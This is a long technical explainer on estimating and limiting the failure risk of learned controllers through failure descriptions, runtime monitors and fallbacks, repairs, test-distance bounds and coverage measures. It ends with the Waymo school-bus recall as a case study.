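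Under this approach, a single failure can also do much more damage than a rise from 0.1% to 0.16%. Salako and Muhammad imagine a monitor that makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, either a false alarm or a missed danger. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who distinguishes the two types of error may need 10 trillion. If the assessor's prior evidence does not rule out that one type of error is impossible, no number of correct decisions is enough. The most pessimistic explanation is then that the assessor's earlier confidence depended on that type of error being impossible, which the error has just disproved. A failure outside a supposedly complete description would have a similar effect on anyone whose confidence came from the description.

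Testing can show that a controller meets the targets for less severe hazards. The limit for a major failure condition is one failure in 100,000 hours. Testing against that limit requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in a year. For a minor condition, 3,000 hours without a failure are enough.

### Targets for separate conditions

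A single residual failure rate is an average, so it can hide a condition in which the system hardly works. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore estimates a component's performance separately for each combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. It tests a network that detects people in road images.

| Condition | People in the images | Found by the network |
|---|---|---|
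| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The figure for all conditions together doesn't show the problem in fog. It is also much more certain than the figure for fog, which is based on 22 people. Herd and colleagues account for this uncertainty by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate becomes 6/24 = 25%. For trucks on foggy nights, where the network missed the only truck in the data, the estimate becomes 1/3 instead of zero, with a warning that it is based on almost no data.

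They then weight the estimates by how often each condition occurs. The overall average for people stays the same, but its stated uncertainty is 21 times as large as when they pool all the data. An engineer can see from the separate estimates where the network is weak and where it needs more tests. This helps with the premise that the system is safe enough elsewhere, because it shows where that premise has little evidence.

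Patel and Jung used a strict test to check whether a target met in one condition is also met in another. Their detectors use a threshold to discard detections that are too uncertain. Counting every scan as a separate test, they found that some thresholds chosen on nearby cars or in clear weather exceeded a 10% limit on wrong detections at long range or in rain. At the stricter limit of 1%, the thresholds that did pass in the new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Like the two crude rules that make the late-braking car safe, they met the target by giving up a lot that was fine. These results are weaker because the scans depend on one another. When whole recordings were counted as the separate tests instead, the data could not show that any threshold met or missed the 1% limit.

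Setting a separate target for each condition requires many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 tests without a failure. To show this for each of eight conditions, with 95% confidence in all eight results together, they have to divide the 5% chance of error by eight, as Patel and Jung recommend for arguments that depend on several results. Each condition then needs 505 tests without a failure, or 4,040 in total. Tests in rare conditions are the hardest to collect, though engineers can deliberately record more of them.

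In both studies, people chose the conditions beforehand. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate excludes unlisted situations, and that failures may cluster within a listed one, for example among people in dark clothes at night. A failure description could suggest better divisions because it comes from the system's own failures. For the late-braking car, it would suggest separate estimates above and below 15 m/s, a division that no list of weather and lighting conditions would include. The engineers would still need new tests above and below that speed.

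### Starting from the safe side

Engineers can describe a safe region instead of a failure region, and exclude everything outside it. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) does this using a classifier with one adjustable number that makes its predicted safe region larger or smaller. For each unsafe test, engineers can calculate the setting at which the region just excludes it. They then choose a setting strict enough to exclude all the unsafe tests, or all but a few.

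If the region excludes every unsafe test, the engineers can calculate the number of tests they need with the same formula as before, (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. So they can use the same tests to set the size of the region and support the bound, as long as they fixed everything else about the classifier beforehand. Leaving a few unsafe tests inside gives a larger region but takes more tests. For a limit of 1%, the published rule requires about 2,240 tests instead of 299, and allows 11 unsafe ones to remain in the region.

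The guarantee's formula limits the share of all starts that are both inside the region and unsafe, but the accompanying text describes it as limiting the share of starts inside the region that are unsafe. These shares differ greatly when the region is small. If the region contains a tenth of all starts and one in ten of those is unsafe, the formula gives 1%, but a system that operates only inside the region fails 10% of the time.

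Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the operating domain directly from recorded conditions that engineers consider acceptable. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a function αᵢ that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The program combines them into a single score for any new condition x:

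α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5, the score is 0.75. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. If engineers have marked a condition as unacceptable, the program narrows the functions around nearby points until that condition's score is well below the threshold.

A condition unlike anything in the records is outside the domain, so a failure there does no harm as long as the system stays inside. With a list of failures, the same condition would instead count as safe until somebody found a failure in it.

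However, Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold to limit how often the domain excludes an acceptable condition. This doesn't limit how often it includes a failing one, so the domain could contain a narrow strip of failures between recorded successes, like the one the pendulum networks had. The domain's boundary also depends on many overlapping functions, which a computer can evaluate easily but a person can't check by reading. Engineers would still need fresh tests inside the domain to bound the failure rate.

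## Using a description to restrict or repair the controller

A failure description makes a system safer only if someone acts on it. Without changing the learned controller, engineers can keep the system out of the described region or hand control to a fallback there. They can also change the controller so that it fails from fewer states. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes both kinds of response to what monitors find in operation. The system can switch from an advanced controller to a basic one, or its designers can add the new scenario to the training data.

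### Total risk with a fallback

Suppose a fallback takes over in every run that starts in the described region. Let q be the share of runs that start there, f the fallback's failure rate in those runs, and p the residual failure rate. Then

total risk = q × f + (1 − q) × p.

If 5% of runs start in the region, the fallback fails in 1% of them, and the learned controller fails in 0.1% of the rest, the total is

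0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.05% + 0.095% = 0.145%.

About two thirds of this risk comes from outside the described region, where each run is a tenth as likely to fail but there are 19 times as many runs. A perfect fallback would lower the total only to 0.095%, and halving the residual failure rate, the rate outside the region, would lower it almost as much. Establishing the residual rate also takes about ten times as many failure-free tests as establishing the fallback's failure rate.

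Engineers can lower the residual rate by widening the description, but the fallback then handles more runs. Suppose a wider rule covers 20% of runs and leaves a residual rate of 0.01%, while the fallback still fails in 1% of its runs. The total failure rate rises to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.01% = 0.208%, because the learned controller had failed in only 0.58% of the added runs, less often than the fallback does.

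### Acting while the fallback can still succeed

How often the fallback fails depends heavily on when it takes over. Suppose the late-braking car has a fallback that brakes immediately. At 20 m/s, the learned controller crashes from any distance below 60 m, and the fallback needs 40 m to stop. Switching to the fallback at 60 m leaves one second to spare, but switching at 39 m is too late. No fallback can prevent a crash when d is below v²/10, so the operator has to keep the car out of those states.

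Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tested such a rule in simulation. A car with a simple lane-following program drives near a parked car. A decision tree uses the distances from the moving car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast those distances are changing, and the steering angle to predict whether the cars will collide one second later. If it predicts a collision, the car brakes. Cluitmans repeatedly ran the car with the tree active, added the tree's mistakes to the data and fitted a new tree.

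| Scenario | Collisions without the tree | Collisions with the tree | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a road | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out from behind the parked car | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

When the tree gave an alarm a full second beforehand, braking always prevented the collision. The remaining collisions all happened without such an alarm. In the harder scenario, the car stopped in twice as many runs as would have ended in a collision, so at least half of those stops were unnecessary. The final tree for that scenario had 415 nodes, too many to print in the thesis or for an assessor to check. These final figures come from the scenes used to train the first tree, so they do not test performance on new scenes.

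For some failures, there may be no good moment to act. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a simulated robot arm under a version of the OpenVLA controller. They saved the state every eight steps, then restarted the run several times from each save. In 14 of the 66 failures, the controller had an estimated 50% or better chance of success from at least one save if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of any object and retracts, raised that count to 34 failures. In the other 32, neither response reached 50% from any save, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have made either one likely to succeed.

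Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, assuming the robot restarts the task after each alarm. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit was 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. All the failures in this study were runs that hit a time limit, so missing one wasted only time. A missed collision would do more harm, which would justify accepting more false alarms.

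### When the system cannot measure the variables

A rule can fire only if the system can evaluate it on board. Cluitmans did not let the tree use the cars' absolute positions, which are available in the simulator but would not be available to a real car. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (2023) concludes that if a monitor can neither measure nor estimate what it needs, engineers have to redesign the system, for example by giving the monitor access to more measured outputs.

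If the rule depends on something the operator knows beforehand, such as the time of day, engineers can turn it into a limit on when the system may run. If a sensor is merely inaccurate, they can widen the rule. If a distance sensor may read 5 m too high, for example, the late-braking car's rule has to fire at a reading of 65 m instead of 60 m. Engineers then have to measure the rule's recall using the sensor's readings, because a rule that catches every failure when given true distances may miss some when given measured ones.

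The problem is harder for the taxiing aircraft, because the network that estimates its position and heading is the same one whose errors cause the failures. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a *failure detector*, to recognise dangerous situations directly from the camera image. They calculated an approximate failure region for several runways, times of day and cloud conditions, and labelled 240,000 simulated images according to whether the aircraft's state lay inside it.

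They then used 40,000 held-out pictures to set the alarm threshold so that the detector would catch 99.5% of failing pictures. This method, called *conformal prediction*, guarantees that the detector will catch at least 99.5% of failures on average in new pictures from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee covers failures as defined by the calculated region, which is an approximation, and it does not extend to new runways or lighting conditions.

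The tests included two new runways and took place in evening light, which was absent from the training pictures. Average recall was still 99.2%, but accuracy fell from 94.3% at an ordinary threshold to 89.8%. On the San Francisco runway in clear weather, the detector caught 99.9% of failing pictures but classified only 72.3% of all pictures correctly, raising false alarms on more than a quarter of them. The detector was poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines, which appeared on one test runway but on none of the training runways.

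In one version of the fallback, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags a picture. This reduced the failure region from 25.75% to 14.83% of the volume considered. Part of the remaining region may be due to how slowly the aircraft brakes. At the 25 pictures a second the system achieved, it would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. Another version replaces the network's estimates with a noisy satellite position whenever the detector flags a picture, which also shrank the region considerably.

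An assessor cannot tell from the failure detector's weights which pictures it will flag, so the detector is not a readable description. It can enforce a restriction, but the assessor has to judge the detector by testing it.

### REGUARD: rules from the worst cases

Threshold rules can do the same job in a readable form if the controller already receives meaningful numbers. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, which learns such rules for three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

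Poor performance alone does not show that a controller made a mistake, because no controller can send data over a dead connection. REGUARD therefore measures *regret*, the gap between the learned controller and the best of several reference methods under identical conditions. It works in rounds:

1. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, looks for realistic network conditions with the largest regret.
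2. REGUARD compares the controller's actions with those of the best reference method, and labels states where the controller was too aggressive or too cautious.
3. It learns rules that recognise those states from the controller's current observations and correct the action. Where no rule applies, the controller's action stands.
4. It searches again, this time against the protected controller, adds the new cases to the old ones and learns all the rules afresh.

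For example, Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. One rule marks a state as risky if the new job is small, the load is uneven, slow server 1 has a backlog, and fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job. Other rules then list the permitted servers, and Park picks the one it ranks highest.

| Controller | Gap before | After one round | After three rounds | Gap in normal conditions |
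|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

The gaps after each round come from a new search against the protected controller, which is a much stricter test than replaying the old cases. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases worsened it, by a factor of up to 15 for Sage.

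Hè and colleagues prove that the regret their search finds is a lower bound on the controller's worst-case regret, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound. Their theorem does limit how far the true worst case can exceed the regret found, but that limit depends on the search's error, which is unknown. The 3.8% for Sage therefore means that a capable search no longer found large gaps, though a larger gap may still exist. The study also measured lost performance, not crashes or injuries.

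### Different limits for different manoeuvres

A restriction can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path from camera images and writes a sentence explaining its decision. They added noise at four strengths to 1,996 recorded driving clips. The limit for each manoeuvre is the strongest noise at which the average path error stays less than 15% above its level on clean images. For all clips together, the limit is a noise strength of 50.

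They also graded the failures by severity. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, they sorted the change in the planned path into one of six bands by size and counted the top two bands as severe.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
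| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |

The model tolerates more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors at stop signals are severe four times as often. A traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, but if the model misses it, the car drives on instead of stopping. An operator who set noise limits by tolerance alone would therefore allow more noise where errors are more often severe. The total-risk formula also ignores severity, because it counts all failures equally. Engineers can correct this by calculating the risk separately for each level of severity.

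The limits are uncertain. All the intervals overlap, and on the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the average error at a noise strength of 70 exceeded the allowance by only 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). With slightly different clips, the overall limit could have been 70. The severity bands measure changes in the planned path and include no data on collisions. To apply these limits, a car would also have to measure its own camera noise and recognise its current manoeuvre, whereas the study took the manoeuvres from labels in the dataset.

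### Repairing the controller

Engineers can instead use the described failures to improve the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues added pictures from the failure region of one runway to the original training data and retrained the aircraft's vision network. The failure region shrank by 20%. On a second runway, the network's average error fell by 10%, but the aircraft failed from some states where the old controller had succeeded. Some of the failures there involved another runway merging from the right, which the added pictures did not show.

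Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, turn repair into a loop with four steps:

1. *Find unsafe runs.* A program simulates many runs and favours outcomes that lead towards failure.
2. *Analyse them.* For each unsafe run, it looks for the *fault*, the action that took the system from a state where safety was still certain with the right actions to one where it was not.
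3. *Fix the faults.* It changes the controller as little as possible so that it no longer takes those actions in those states.
4. *Verify.* When the search finds no new faults, a separate program tries to prove the controller safe. If it finds an unsafe run instead, the loop continues with that run.

The controllers in this study are groups of 20 small decision trees. Each tree scores every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. If the totals in a faulty state are 3.0 for "drive on" and 2.6 for "brake", the smallest fix changes the leaf scores for that state by slightly more than 0.4 in all, so that the controller brakes. Cascioli and colleagues reject ordinary retraining for this step because it does not guarantee that the faulty decisions will change. With a neural network, it is harder to keep a small edit from changing other decisions, since any weight may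 affect any decision.

Editing a leaf also affects other states that reach it, which usually helped. In one task with a truck on a one-way road, the edits reduced the share of unsafe starts from 100% to 1.2%, while correcting only the faulty states reduced it to 95.3%.

| Task | Unsafe starts, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, one version | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | no |
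| Aircraft-parts logistics, five jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | yes |
| Truck on a one-way road | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | no |
| Truck on an icy two-way road | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | yes |
| Car following another | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | no |

The loop ended with a proof of safety in 6 of the 21 tasks listed. In most of the others, the verifier ran out of time or memory. On the icy two-way road, the loop without the proof step stopped because the search found no new faults, although 29.3% of the test starts were still unsafe. The verifier then found an unsafe run that the search had missed, and further repairs reduced the unsafe share to zero. Repairs made the block-stacking controller safer but worse at its task, because they made it go round in circles.

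### What engineers must test again after a repair

After engineers repair a controller, an assessor can no longer rely on the old description to identify where it fails. Suppose retraining removes the late-braking car's delay above 15 m/s but introduces a one-second delay at speeds up to 10 m/s. The failure region shrinks from 27.5% to 21.1% of the space, so the controller has improved. But the new failures form a strip of area 10²/2 = 50, entirely outside the old description. The residual failure rate there rises from zero to 50/3,262.5 = 1.5%, so a certificate based on the old description would be wrong.

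In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) found that retraining controllers on their crashes made them more robust but could also introduce new faults. To catch these, they kept 1,000 random test cases separate from the crashes used for repair. A set that size reveals common new faults but can easily miss rare ones. It has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one start in a thousand.

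After a repair, an assessor needs new evidence for every part of the total-risk formula:

- the residual failure rate, from fresh random tests outside whichever region the new certificate describes;
- the fallback's failure rate, because the new controller may hand over at different speeds or positions;
- the share of runs in the described region, if the repair changes where the system operates.

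Engineers also have to recalibrate any failure detector trained on the old failure region and repeat any proof about the old controller. Rerunning the old failure cases shows which ones the repair fixed. Until this work is done, the operator can keep the old restrictions in place.

Engineers can avoid some of this work by making small, explicit changes. If a recorded run of a tree-based controller never reached an edited leaf, the repaired controller would have taken the same actions throughout, so the result still counts. The same applies to runs in which none of REGUARD's rules would have changed an action. Engineers need to repeat only the other runs, provided they did not use any of these tests to design the repair. Retraining a neural network can change its action in any state, so engineers cannot assume that any of the old results still count.

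## Failures that no test has shown

Thorough testing of a repaired controller still leaves some failures undiscovered. A failure description may or may not cover them, depending on why the tests missed them. The late-braking car gives an example of each case.

| Kind of unseen failure | Example | Can a tree that uses speed and distance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An untested state inside the described region | nobody ran the start at 25 m/s and 80 m, but the rule "v above 15 and d below v + v²/10" includes it | yes, it already does |
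| A separate region in the same variables | the car also brakes late below 10 m/s, but all the slow tests started far from the obstacle | yes, but usually only after a test has failed there |
| A missing variable | every test took place on a dry road, and now it is raining | only by also covering starts that are safe on a dry road |
| A change since the tests | engineers have retrained the controller | not reliably |

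The main reason to learn a rule that describes where a controller fails, rather than just list its crashes, is that the rule also covers all the starting states between the ones someone has tried.

A tree can also describe a separate region if its questions can trace the region's shape, which ALO-Trees could not do for a circle. But nothing leads a tree-learning program to add the necessary questions until a test fails in that region. An over-approximation from a proof would already include it.

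More questions about speed and distance cannot make up for a missing variable. For example, the start at 20 m/s and 70 m is safe on a dry road but not on the wet road described earlier. Engineers who test in both kinds of weather can tell that something is missing because the same start gives different results, but they get no such evidence if every test is run in the dry. Engineers who know about wet roads can make the tree conservative enough for both conditions, but the described region then grows from 27.5% of the space to about 40%.

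A controller that has been changed or repaired may fail in ways the old description does not cover. Descriptions that do not depend on the controller, such as the formulas proved for ACAS X, are more likely to stay accurate after a change, but someone still has to check each new ACAS X table against them.

### A label for every state

A decision tree divides the whole space among its leaves, so it labels every state, including states far from any test. Suppose engineers test the late-braking car only at speeds up to 20 m/s, and the resulting tree has a leaf "v above 15 and d at least 60: safe". No start in the tested part of that leaf fails. But the leaf extends to 30 m/s, so the tree also labels the untested part above 20 m/s safe. That part makes up two thirds of the leaf, and 31% of starts in it end in a crash.

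A missing warning may mean that many nearby tests succeeded or that nobody ran any, so it is not evidence of safety. A simple precaution is to print the number of tests and the range of tested values next to each leaf. An assessor who reads "safe, 400 tests, speeds from 15 to 20 m/s" can see that at 28 m/s the label is a guess.

Engineers can also add a third label for states without enough evidence, as the polytopic trees do for unclassified states. Similarly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned component output "unknown" when its assumptions do not hold or its uncertainty is too high, instead of passing on a result that may be wrong.

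### Estimating how often new failure modes appear

Engineers cannot count the failures that they have not seen, but they can estimate how often new kinds will turn up. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a mechanism or a description. Suppose a system has failed n times in operation, and s of its failure modes have occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

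chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode ≈ s / n.

Suppose engineers sort 200 failures into seven modes. Three modes account for 120, 50 and 26 failures, and the other four account for one each. The estimate is 4/200 = 2%.

Each failure was once the latest one, so engineers can estimate how often further failures will be new by setting each of the 200 aside in turn and comparing it with the other 199. A failure will look new only if its mode occurred once. This is true of four of the 200, so about 2% of further failures should also look new.

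This follows algebraically. If a mode makes up a share q of all failures, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n failures is n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes, known and unknown, gives the expected value of s, the number of modes seen exactly once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a failure belongs to a mode missing from n − 1 other failures.

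The 2% is an estimate, not an upper bound. If the expected number of modes seen once were nine, a sample would still contain four or fewer about 5% of the time, so the true chance could easily be 4%. The 2% is also a share of failures, not of runs. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs, a 2% chance means a new failure mode appears about once in 50,000 runs. The estimate does not measure how severe that failure will be.

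The estimate is valid only if the failures are a random sample from operation and engineers sort them into modes by a fixed rule. The result depends heavily on that rule. If engineers decide that two of the four single failures share a mechanism, only two modes remain that occurred once, and the estimate falls to 1%. If they instead treat each of the 26 failures in the third mode as its own mode, it rises to 15%. They should therefore write down the rule before they look at the failures. The leaves of a decision tree can serve as the rule, but engineers need another way to sort failures that the tree labels safe, and refitting the tree changes the modes.

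Failures from stress tests do not meet the sampling condition, so the formula mostly measures how the program searches. A search that returns to successful opening moves keeps finding the same modes, which lowers s, while a search designed to find variety raises it. In the stress tests of ACAS X, the 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS came from only 10 starting situations.

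### Test distances for the remaining risk

Random driving can expose any kind of failure that occurs under current conditions, including those that depend on a variable nobody has thought of. The car industry therefore uses long test drives to limit the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO 21448 places in area 3. Betschinske and colleagues set out the calculation for automatic emergency braking. If A is the highest acceptable rate of false stops per kilometre and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is only just too bad, the car must drive

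distance = −ln(α) / A

without a single false stop. This is the zero-failure bound again, with kilometres in place of tests. With the earlier invented limit of one false stop per 2 million km, the distances are as follows.

| Confidence (1 − α) | Distance without a false stop |
|---|---|
| 67% | 2.2 million km |
| 95% | 6.0 million km |
| 99% | 9.2 million km |

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, and raising that to 99% makes the distance 4.6 times as long. The formula gives 4.2 times when starting from 67% and 4.6 times when starting from 63%. At 67%, a system that only just exceeds the limit would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

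If a false stop happens before the test ends, the system fails. The engineers cannot drive further to make up for it, because that would give a poor system another chance to pass by luck. Depending on how serious the event was, they have to modify the system and start a new test.

The distances become impractical when no driver is supervising, because a missed obstacle can then kill someone and the acceptable rate is much lower. For an invented limit of one fatal crash per 500 million km, the distance at 95% confidence is 1.5 billion km. Betschinske and colleagues note that under a draft specification, ISO/TS 5083, the appropriate distance for the first level of automation without constant supervision is about the same as for today's driver assistance. Driving that far would be feasible, but it would support a much weaker bound than the formula requires.

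They examine ten ways to reduce the distance. One is to account for false stops that harm nobody. Suppose another car is following closely in one false stop out of ten, and its driver fails to react in time in one of five such cases. Then only one false stop in 50 causes a collision. If the limit of one per 2 million km applies to collisions, the system may stop falsely once per 40,000 km, and 120,000 km of driving is enough for 95% confidence. But the factor of 50 comes from known situations. If an unknown condition causes false stops mainly in dense motorway traffic, a far larger share of them will end in collisions.

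Another way is to split the failure rate into how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does:

failure rate = rate of the condition × chance of failure given the condition.

Engineers can then measure the two numbers separately, for example by collecting many cases of the condition on a test track. In the standard's example, the failure is detecting an object too late to avoid it, which can only happen when there is an object, so the condition covers every failure by definition. A condition from a learned failure description is not guaranteed to cover them all. If it covers 84% of failures, as the ACAS X tree did in its tests, the product of the two numbers leaves out the other 16%.

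*Extreme value analysis* estimates how often collisions happen from the distribution of near misses, which are much more common. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than counting collisions would require. The method works best when collisions are extreme versions of near misses. The data may contain no sign of a failure that happens abruptly, without milder versions beforehand.

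Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### Measuring how well tests fill the space

Engineers can measure how much of the space of possible situations their tests have covered, instead of counting kilometres. The simplest method is to divide each variable into intervals and calculate the share of the resulting cells that contain a test. With ten intervals each for speed and distance, there are 100 cells, and 300 random tests reach about 95% of them. With six variables, there are a million cells, and reaching 95% takes about three million random tests.

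A full grid does not rule out failures within a cell. A better measure for that purpose is the largest gap, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest test. If every state has a test within 2 m, any failure region that contains a circle of radius 2 m must also contain a test. Tests can still miss narrower regions. To be sure of hitting the pendulum's unsafe strip between angles of 0.05 and 0.10, tests would have to be less than 0.05 apart. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour does not always change smoothly between tests, although engineers often assume it does. They also cite a survey that found no method that guarantees smooth change.

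Both measures cover only the variables someone has chosen. Tests of the late-braking car on a dry road could fill every cell of speed and distance without revealing anything about wet roads.

Other measures count types of driving scenario. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Hauer and colleagues on the chance that a set of driving data is still missing a scenario type of a given frequency. For a type that occurs on one trip in 1,000, that chance is 5% after 3,000 random trips. De Gelder and colleagues measure how completely a data set includes the activities that make up scenarios, and how well a collection of scenarios covers the operating domain. These measures can miss types that the data collection systematically avoids, such as driving in snow if the fleet stays in the garage whenever it snows. Betschinske and colleagues also found no published threshold for how much coverage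 is enough.

Zheng and colleagues propose to measure coverage over *symbolic world models*, which represent a scene as a list of objects with their properties and relations, for example "a bus, stopped, stop arm out, in the oncoming lane". They argue that safety requirements concern objects and their motion, not pixels, and that the variety of a network's inputs or the activity of its neurons is only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. With a world model, testers could discover that no test had ever combined a stopped bus with a car approaching from a side street, which they could not learn by counting different camera images.

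The proposal is a research agenda, and its value depends on what the model can express. A model with no term for a wet road cannot describe failures that depend on one, just as a grid of speed and distance cannot. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between physical observations and symbols is often incomplete in open surroundings, and they advise against treating the model as unquestionable truth.

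| Measure | Full coverage would mean | Failures it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | a test in every cell | small regions within a cell, missing variables |
| Largest gap | a test near every state | regions narrower than the gap, missing variables |
| Scenario types | every listed type has occurred | unlisted types, rare cases within a type |
| Symbolic world model | every expressible combination has occurred | anything the model cannot express |

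These coverage measures are most useful for finding untested areas where a tree's "safe" labels have no support. They don't measure how often the controller fails. If the controller changes, the coverage no longer applies, because the tests were run on the old version.

### Withholding a known failure mode

Engineers can test directly whether a description anticipates new failures by pretending not to know about some old ones:

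1. Sort the known failures into modes.
2. Remove every failure of one mode from the data.
3. Fit the description again without them.
4. Count how many of the removed failures lie inside the new described region.
5. Repeat this for each mode.

Holding back a random share of the data, as is usual, is an easier test because the rest still contains examples of every common failure mode. Lee and colleagues held back a random 30% of their ACAS X encounters, so the tree's 84% recall applies mostly to kinds of near collision that were also in its training data.

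For the late-braking car, the result depends on where the withheld mode lies. If engineers withhold the unavoidable crashes, no tests remain where d is below v²/10. Above 15 m/s, the nearest remaining tests are crashes caused by the delay, so a tree would probably label the empty area "crash" and catch all the withheld crashes there. Below 15 m/s, the nearest tests are safe, so the tree would miss the withheld crashes. The unavoidable crashes cover an area of 900, of which 787.5 is above 15 m/s, so the tree would catch 87.5% of them.

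If engineers withhold the crashes caused by the delay, they leave an empty strip between the unavoidable crashes and the safe starts. A program that draws the edge halfway across the strip would catch half of the withheld crashes. Both scores are this high only because the two failure modes are next to each other. If the withheld mode were surrounded by safe tests, the score would be close to zero.

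Neither Lee and colleagues nor Hutchison and colleagues tested their trees this way. The closest result in the studies discussed so far comes from the taxiing aircraft's failure detector, which is a network, not a tree. It was poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines, which none of its training runways had.

The check can be combined with the Good–Turing estimate. If 2% of failures belong to new modes and the description catches 30% of the withheld modes, about 1.4% of failures will be both new and outside the description. This assumes that future modes resemble the known ones. That is optimistic, because engineers tend to find the most common and obvious modes first.

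### School buses and driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis test these ideas on public roads. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car failed to do so. According to NHTSA, the car came from a side street, drove past children getting off a bus, turned left across the front of the bus and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

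Waymo described the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to clear the path.

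This failure came from a change to the controller. The feature already existed, but according to the recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the new release, so tests of the older software could not have revealed it. The description also depends on a variable inside the software, which is whether the software has classified the car as blocking someone. A tree that used only the bus's signals and the positions of the vehicles might not be able to distinguish a case where the car waited from one where it drove on.

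Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and to no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test drive of a million miles on the same roads would have had a 43% chance of producing no citations. The behaviour was more common than the citations, because the first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, did not lead to a citation.

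Waymo installed a software fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but cars continued to pass stopped buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo had said updates would solve the problem. Some of these may have happened before every car had the update, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* includes one on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025.

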